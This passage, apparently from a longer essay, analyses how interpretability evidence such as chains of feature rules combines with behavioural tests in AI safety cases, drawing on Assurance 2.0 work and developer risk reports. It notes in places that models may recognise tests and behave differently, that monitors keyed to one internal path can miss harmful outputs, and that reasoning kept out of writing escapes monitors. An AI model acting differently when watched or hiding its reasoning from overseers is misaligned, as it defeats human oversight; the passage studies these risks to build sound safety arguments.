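These results assume that gates fail at random and independently, but a trained network normally makes the same mistake each time it gets the same input. If three features all miss a request because it is in a language the network barely learned, a vote among them will miss it too.

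A network can also remove errors by rounding. Suppose a signal should be 0 or 1 but arrives with some noise. Two neurons can compute

2 × max(0, x − ¼) − 2 × max(0, x − ¾),

which turns every x below ¼ into exactly 0 and every x above ¾ into exactly 1. Any error smaller than ¼ disappears. Between ¼ and ¾, however, the output changes twice as fast as the input, so K is 2 for this layer. A proof that used only K would count the layer as doubling every error, although it actually erases all the small ones.

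Rounding is harder when features share neurons, because each feature picks up some interference from the others. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that it is still possible. They build a layer of only about m^(2/3) neurons that computes, for every pair among m features, whether both are active. They then add error-correction layers to stop the interference from building up. With these layers, a network with d neurons per layer can emulate a circuit with about d^1.5 signals per layer, and the circuit's depth can grow as any fixed power of d. The proof doesn't show that training produces such networks.

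*The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that a layer can have an average error rate below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs, because the average runs over all the operations in the layer and one wrong operation is enough for failure. For example, a layer with a million operations and an average error rate of one in a million could get one operation wrong on every input. The paper also warns that its reliability results hold for sets of active features chosen without regard to how the network stores them. Someone who knows this can pick features that interfere with each other as much as possible.

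Some evidence suggests that real language models remove small errors. In 2024, Jett Janiak and colleagues gradually moved a model's activations from those for one prompt to those for another. The output often barely changed at first, then changed sharply over a short distance. They call the areas of little change stable regions, and found that these regions became clearer with more training and in larger models.

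But the errors that interpretability tools introduce may still affect a model's output. Also in 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect copies. This changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as random changes of the same size did. Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim later found that the copies did not look unusually harmful when compared with random changes that followed the activations' normal pattern of variation. These results suggest that errors have the least effect in directions the model hardly uses, and more effect when they resemble real differences between inputs.

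In a network with stable regions, small errors vanish, but an error that crosses a region's boundary changes the output completely. Such a network will seem almost perfect in most tests but fail outright on a few inputs. These exceptions are rarer but harder to find in a sample, and a user who keeps rephrasing a request may push it across a boundary.

Damping does not improve the worst-case bound for a chain of rules, because the measured frequency with which B is active given A already includes any correction the network made along the way. The remaining exceptions are the errors it did not correct.

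### When a second path helps

Networks often have more than one path to the same result, which helps if the safety claim is only about the result. Suppose A can lead to C through either B or another feature D, and either path is enough. Like a backup premise, the second path helps most if the two rarely fail on the same prompts. A rule graph that includes only the path through B would then underestimate how reliably A leads to C, which is a safe mistake.

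The second path is dangerous when the claim is about B. Suppose C is now a harmful output, and a safety team monitors B because every path to C in the rule graph goes through it. If 100 out of 1,000 harmful outputs arise through D while B is inactive, the monitor misses all 100. Removing B might not stop the harmful outputs either, because they can still arise through D.

A hidden path can also make test results misleading. When researchers switch B off and C stays active, they may conclude that B plays no part, although B would have been enough by itself. This problem can be worse in language models, where other components can compensate for the ones switched off. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small predicts which name should come next in a sentence. When they disabled the attention heads that normally supply the name, other heads that had contributed little partly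 compensated for the loss. A graph of the intact model would have given these backup heads very little weight.

To look for a second path, researchers can switch off B alone, then D alone, then both. Next, they start with both off and switch on one at a time. If either path is enough, C disappears only when both are off, and either one can bring it back. If C needs both, switching off either one stops it, and neither can restore it alone. This works only for paths the researchers already suspect. To check for others, they can switch off every known path at once. If C still occurs, the rule graph is missing a path.

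## How should a safety case combine doubts when part of its evidence is a chain of rules?

A chain of rules would rarely be the only evidence for a safety claim. A developer would probably also have tests of the model's behaviour, and would have to work out how much confidence the two justify together. That depends heavily on whether the chain and the tests would fail for the same reasons.

### Claims, subclaims and side-claims

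A safety case divides its main claim into subclaims, then divides those until evidence can support each one directly. A side-claim states a condition that a step of the argument depends on, for example that the tests resembled real use.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a case about cyber misuse. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking such arguments. The claim was that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. It had three subclaims:

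- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

The step times of one, five and one add up to seven only if no time passes between the steps, so the safety case needs a side-claim that there are no delays between them.

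A chain of approximate rules, such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", also needs a side-claim that exceptions to the second rule don't cluster on prompts with A. Assurance 2.0 requires people to check an argument's logic before calculating any confidence, so a reviewer should notice if this side-claim is missing.

A safety case also needs to state exception rates and doubts separately. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) allow some probabilities inside a claim and others outside it. For example, the claim "The model refuses at least 95% of requests for this chemical" includes an exception rate but is still either true or false. An assessor's confidence that the claim is true, say 90%, is stated outside it.

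### Sum of doubts and product of confidences

There are two classic ways to calculate confidence in a claim that depends on all its subclaims. The first adds up the doubts about the subclaims, which applies the bound for valid arguments to a safety case. The second multiplies the confidences, which assumes the subclaims are independent.

Barrett and colleagues tried both with invented numbers.

| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim about that evidence |
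|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Update within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Removal within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Barrett and colleagues also gave the side-claim about delays a confidence of 0.8. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the guaranteed confidence is 0. Multiplying the seven confidences gives 0.17, which they round to 0.2. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven components would need a confidence of about 99.3% by either method. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and a full safety case would have many more components.

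Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the method assumes independence, and that the total doubt equals the sum when the failures are independent. The sum is an upper limit on the total doubt however the failures are related, and the total reaches it only when no two failures can happen together. This mistake could lead someone to abandon the sum when subclaims share a cause of failure, although it is still a valid upper limit then. They point out such a cause in their own example, where the same team and budget may serve detection, updating and removal.

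Both calculations may also give lower confidence when a team splits a vague step into three careful ones, each with a little doubt, even though the argument has improved. Earlier versions of Assurance 2.0 let assessors compensate by raising the result by hand, but Barrett and colleagues criticise this adjustment as subjective.

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed these calculations for Assurance 2.0, withdrew their recommendation to use them generally. They found that the results for the main claim were always very low and hardly reflected the structure of the argument. Treating every subclaim as a link that must hold ignores the several ways subclaims can support a claim.

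### Four ways to combine evidence

Their new method starts from "concerns", possible situations in which a claim would be false. Each concern has a probability, and each piece of evidence rules out some concerns. The remaining doubt is the total probability of the concerns that no evidence rules out.

Evidence is diverse when two methods examine the same claim in different ways. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, which is dangerous because a fault might activate it. Testing leaves a doubt of 5%, and automated analysis of the code leaves 10%. If the two methods' doubts are independent, the analysis removes 90% of the doubt left by testing, so the combined doubt is 0.5%.

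They then suppose that the assessor is only 90% confident that the two methods are independent, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get about 89.5%. This can't be right, since testing alone gave 95%. Multiplying treats the claim as false whenever the methods aren't independent, but the test results still count in that case. A better estimate is 90% of 99.5% plus 10% of 95%, which is about 99%. This assumes that confidence in the tests is the same whether or not the methods are independent.

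Evidence is partitioned when each piece deals with a different part of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system with two hazards. They assign 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else, including both at once. If confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, their weighted average is 90.5%. With 99% confidence that the list of parts is complete, this falls to 89.6%.

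This average suits a claim about the next dangerous event, which will fall into one of the three parts. It doesn't suit a claim that the system handles every hazard, because a single failure would make that claim false. If the three confidences refer to separate claims that must all be true, adding up their doubts guarantees only 65% confidence in all three together. The weights also matter. A team that weighted requests by how common they are would give the rare chemical in the running example a weight of 0.1%, so it could report high confidence even if the model never refused a request for that chemical.

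One piece of evidence is contained in another when it rules out only concerns that the other also rules out. The combined confidence is then that of the stronger piece. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this case except as a cautious limit when nobody can justify assuming independence. That assumption will often be impossible to justify for evidence from inside a network.

Evidence is cumulative when each subclaim builds on the ones before it and the conclusion needs them all. The confidences in the subclaims still multiply, but each must be the confidence in that subclaim given that the earlier ones are true.

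Bloomfield and Rushby apply the formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. For the cumulative case, they suppose that confidence in the second subclaim rises to 89% if the first is true, and that confidence in the third rises to 95% if the first two are true.

| How the subclaims combine | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| All needed, with no assumption about dependence (sum of doubts) | 55% |
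| All needed and independent (product) | 61.2% |
| Cumulative | 76.1% |
| Partitioned, with equal weights | 85% |
| Contained | 90% |
| Diverse and independent | 99.7% |

With the same three starting confidences, the doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending on the formula. The choice of formula therefore matters much more than whether an assessor gives a subclaim 85% or 88%.

### Is a chain of rules cumulative?

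Bloomfield and Rushby use Barrett and colleagues' example to illustrate the cumulative case. With the side-claims about the evidence included, the confidences are 48% for detection, 81% for updating and 56% for removal, which they multiply to get 21.8%. They call this result exact rather than approximate, because updating starts from a detected attack and removal also depends on what came before.

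Their calculation omits the side-claim about delays. Including it lowers the result to 17.4%. The calculation is also exact only if the 81% for updating assumes that detection succeeded. The subclaim's wording, "within five days of detecting an attack", suggests that it does. But the numbers are invented, and Barrett and colleagues multiplied them on the assumption that the subclaims were independent. If the same team handles both detection and updating, a successful detection is evidence that the team is competent, so confidence in the update should probably be higher than 81%.

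A chain of rules fits the cumulative pattern only if researchers measure each rule on inputs where all the earlier features are active. The product P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) then has the same form as Bloomfield and Rushby's formula. Multiplying P(B|A) by the more usual P(C|B) is not a cumulative calculation, despite the resemblance, so a chain measured that way needs the side-claim about where the exceptions fall.

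Doubts about the rules should be calculated separately. The chain depends on every rule, so strong evidence for one can't compensate for weak evidence for another. Adding the doubts is therefore a sensible default within a chain, even though Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend it for a whole safety case. With five rules and a 2% doubt about each, the sum is 10%, compared with a combined doubt of 9.6% if the doubts are independent.

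### Are the numbers worth calculating?

In work published in 2016 and 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety cases and found that the methods could produce implausible answers. In one kind of example, a claim has 20 subclaims, and 19 deserve high confidence but one deserves very little. A method that averages these confidence levels will give a high result, although the weak subclaim may be essential.

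Averages also depend on how people divide the argument. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If someone splits the stronger one into ten parts, each still rated 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method applies only to arguments that have already passed a check of their logic and evidence. If confidence in a subclaim were very low, nobody would accept it as true, and the assessment would stop there. They add that natural divisions are rarely arbitrary, and that if someone splits a set of tests into ten smaller sets, each will justify less confidence than the whole.

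The reply deals well with extreme cases, but less well with moderate ones. An assessor might accept a subclaim at 80% confidence, and averaging it with stronger subclaims could then hide the doubt about it. The reply also relies on a threshold for accepting claims, which causes a separate problem when there are many claims. For a chain of rules, an average would be badly misleading. If 19 rules each have a confidence of 99% and one has 50%, the average is 96.6%, but nobody should be more than 50% confident in the chain.

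Another of Graydon and Holloway's examples depends on the side-claim that a list of hazards is complete. With one published method, lowering confidence in that side-claim from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in the side-claim, so their result drops from 89.9% to 0.009%. Multiplying makes sense here because the argument fails if the list is incomplete. It also makes sense for the side-claim about exceptions in a chain of rules, since the chain may guarantee nothing if that side-claim is false.

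A method that avoids known counterexamples still has to be shown to work. Graydon and Holloway wanted further validation before anyone used such methods to help decide whether a critical system should enter service. Barrett and colleagues note that people who propose these methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical cases. Bloomfield and Rushby's report also relies on examples.

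Many practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments. They most often gained confidence through review by colleagues, deliberate searches for objections, and checklists. According to Barrett and colleagues' summary, 13 of the 19 were negative about quantitative methods, one was positive, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone could turn qualitative evidence into a single reliable number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates.

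Diemert and colleagues recruited the participants through their own professional contacts, so the proportions may not be typical. For each of the main quantitative methods, at most two participants said they used it to gain confidence, so the negative views may reflect distrust or the extra work involved more than bad experiences.

Statements of risk can mislead whether they use words or numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, with serious consequences. They also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates that didn't reflect engineers' serious concerns.

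Confidence numbers are easier to defend when we use them only to compare options. Barrett and colleagues consider two objections to their seven-day claim. One is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks, and the other is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. In their example, answering the objection about detection would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while answering the one about managers would raise it only to 0.20. Detection is therefore probably the better place to start, even if 0.17 is inaccurate.

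### An invented case: a chain beside behavioural tests

Suppose a developer claims that a model refuses at least 95% of requests for the rare chemical in the running example. One line of evidence is the chain from the chemical to dangerous requests to refusal. The argument has four parts:

| What the chain needs | Doubt |
|---|---|
| "If A then B" has at most 1% exceptions | 1% |
| "If B then C" has at most 1% exceptions | 1% |
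| The features' labels are correct | 2% |
| Exceptions to "if B then C" are at most four times as common on requests for this chemical as on dangerous requests in general | 6% |

If all four are true, the model fails to refuse at most 1% + 4 × 1% = 5% of the requests, as claimed. The doubts add up to 10%. More than half of this comes from the side-claim about where exceptions fall, so measuring the two rules more precisely would hardly help.

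The other line of evidence is a behavioural test. Experts write 100 requests for the chemical, and the model refuses them all. A model that refused fewer than 95% of such requests would pass this test less than 0.6% of the time. But real users may ask in ways the experts didn't think of, so the assessor sets the doubt at 5%.

Suppose the chain fails 10% of the time and the test fails 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 10% × 5% = 0.5% of the time. If the chain also fails whenever the test does, the combined doubt stays at 5%. The combined doubt could even be zero if the chain is always right when the test misleads, but a developer would need good evidence for that.

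If the chain and the test share a cause of failure, the combined doubt moves towards 5%. In this table, the doubt about the chain is still 10% and the doubt about the test is still 5%, but part of each comes from a single cause that would undermine both. Their other causes of failure are independent.

| Chance that a shared cause undermines both | Combined doubt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
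| 2% | 2.2% |
| 4% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 5% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared cause nearly triples the doubt. If that chance is above one or two percent, the shared cause accounts for most of the remaining doubt, and improving the chain in other ways reduces the doubt only a little.

Several shared causes could make both the chain and the test wrong. The researchers might use the experts' 100 requests to check both "if A then B" and the model's refusals. If real requests use slang or code words that the experts avoided, both checks would be wrong. The researchers might also use the same automatic classifier to identify refusals in the test and to choose examples for labelling the refusal feature. If it misclassifies a polite opening as a refusal, both lines of evidence will wrongly include answers that go on to give the recipe. The model might also detect that it is being tested, and both its activations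 and its answers could then differ from those in real use.

A shared source can make evidence misleading even when it seems remote from that evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe software tests in which the program and the answer key come from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, both may contain the same error, in which case the program will pass. With their illustrative numbers, an incorrect program passes 33% of the time. After a check that the specification is suitable for testing, this falls to 13%.

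In the same example, confidence in a program is 98.5% before any testing and 99.5% after it passes the tests but before this check. An assessor who looked only at the 99.5% would give the tests far too much credit.

The doubts left by the chain and the behavioural test can likewise depend on the same prior confidence. Suppose the assessor was 80% confident in the claim (odds of 4 to 1) before seeing either, perhaps because earlier models had refused such requests. The test alone would raise the odds to 19 to 1 (95%), a factor of 4.75, and the chain alone would raise them to 9 to 1 (90%), a factor of 2.25. Together they give odds of about 43 to 1, a doubt of 2.3%, if the test and the chain are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Multiplying the two separate doubts, 5% and 10%, would count the prior confidence twice. If the assessor was already 90% confident, a chain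 that leaves them at 90% adds nothing, and the doubt is 5%.

A developer who can't rule out these problems should report 5% as the combined doubt, and mention 0.5% only as the figure that would hold if the doubts were independent. To justify a lower figure than 5%, the developer could check the chain on requests collected from real users and have people who had no part in the behavioural test judge the refusals. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise recommend trying different assumptions about dependence, and looking more closely if the result changes much.

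The exception rate and the doubt still have to come together when someone asks how likely the model is to answer a request. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong.

The model answers at most 5% of requests if the argument is right, but might answer all of them if it is wrong. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, the overall risk is at most 95% × 5% + 5% × 100%, or about 9.8%. If that chance is 0.5%, the overall risk is at most about 5.5%. Quoting only the 5% exception rate would leave out the possibility that the argument is wrong.

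### How developers combine evidence now

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report combines diverse evidence in words. It concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, based on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. The report rates the misalignment "unlikely" on two of these lines and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

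Whether these grades justify "very unlikely" depends on how much the four lines overlap. Suppose "unlikely" meant 15% and "somewhat unlikely" meant 30%. The combined doubt would be 0.2% if the lines failed independently, but 15% if the weaker lines ruled out nothing that the strongest left open. Some overlap is likely, because the record of earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and the assessment of the current models depends on a similar ability. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could affect several lines at once.

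Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

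This is close to the contained case. Most of the confidence comes from one line of evidence, limited capability, and the other lines rule out few of the concerns it leaves. A developer in that position can't expect the other lines to replace it when models become more capable. If a method would give much the same result whether the risk was high or low, a reassuring result from it should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

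An outside review can also share sources with the case it examines. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find weak reasoning but had little chance of finding facts that Anthropic had missed or left out. Still, examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions.

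Anthropic uses evidence from inside its models in a supporting role. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. These tools are not chains of rules, but anyone who uses a chain in a safety case would also have to decide how much to rely on it.

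An unreliable tool can still be useful as a second source of evidence. If a behavioural test leaves 5% doubt and an internal check has a 50% chance of failing, the combined doubt is 2.5%, provided the two fail independently. If the internal check were the only evidence, the doubt would be 50%.

Internal evidence may also cover concerns that other methods leave unaddressed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, people who read only their outputs and written reasoning will miss more. An internal check could catch some of what they miss, provided its developers did not rely on those same outputs and written reasoning to decide what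 the model was thinking.
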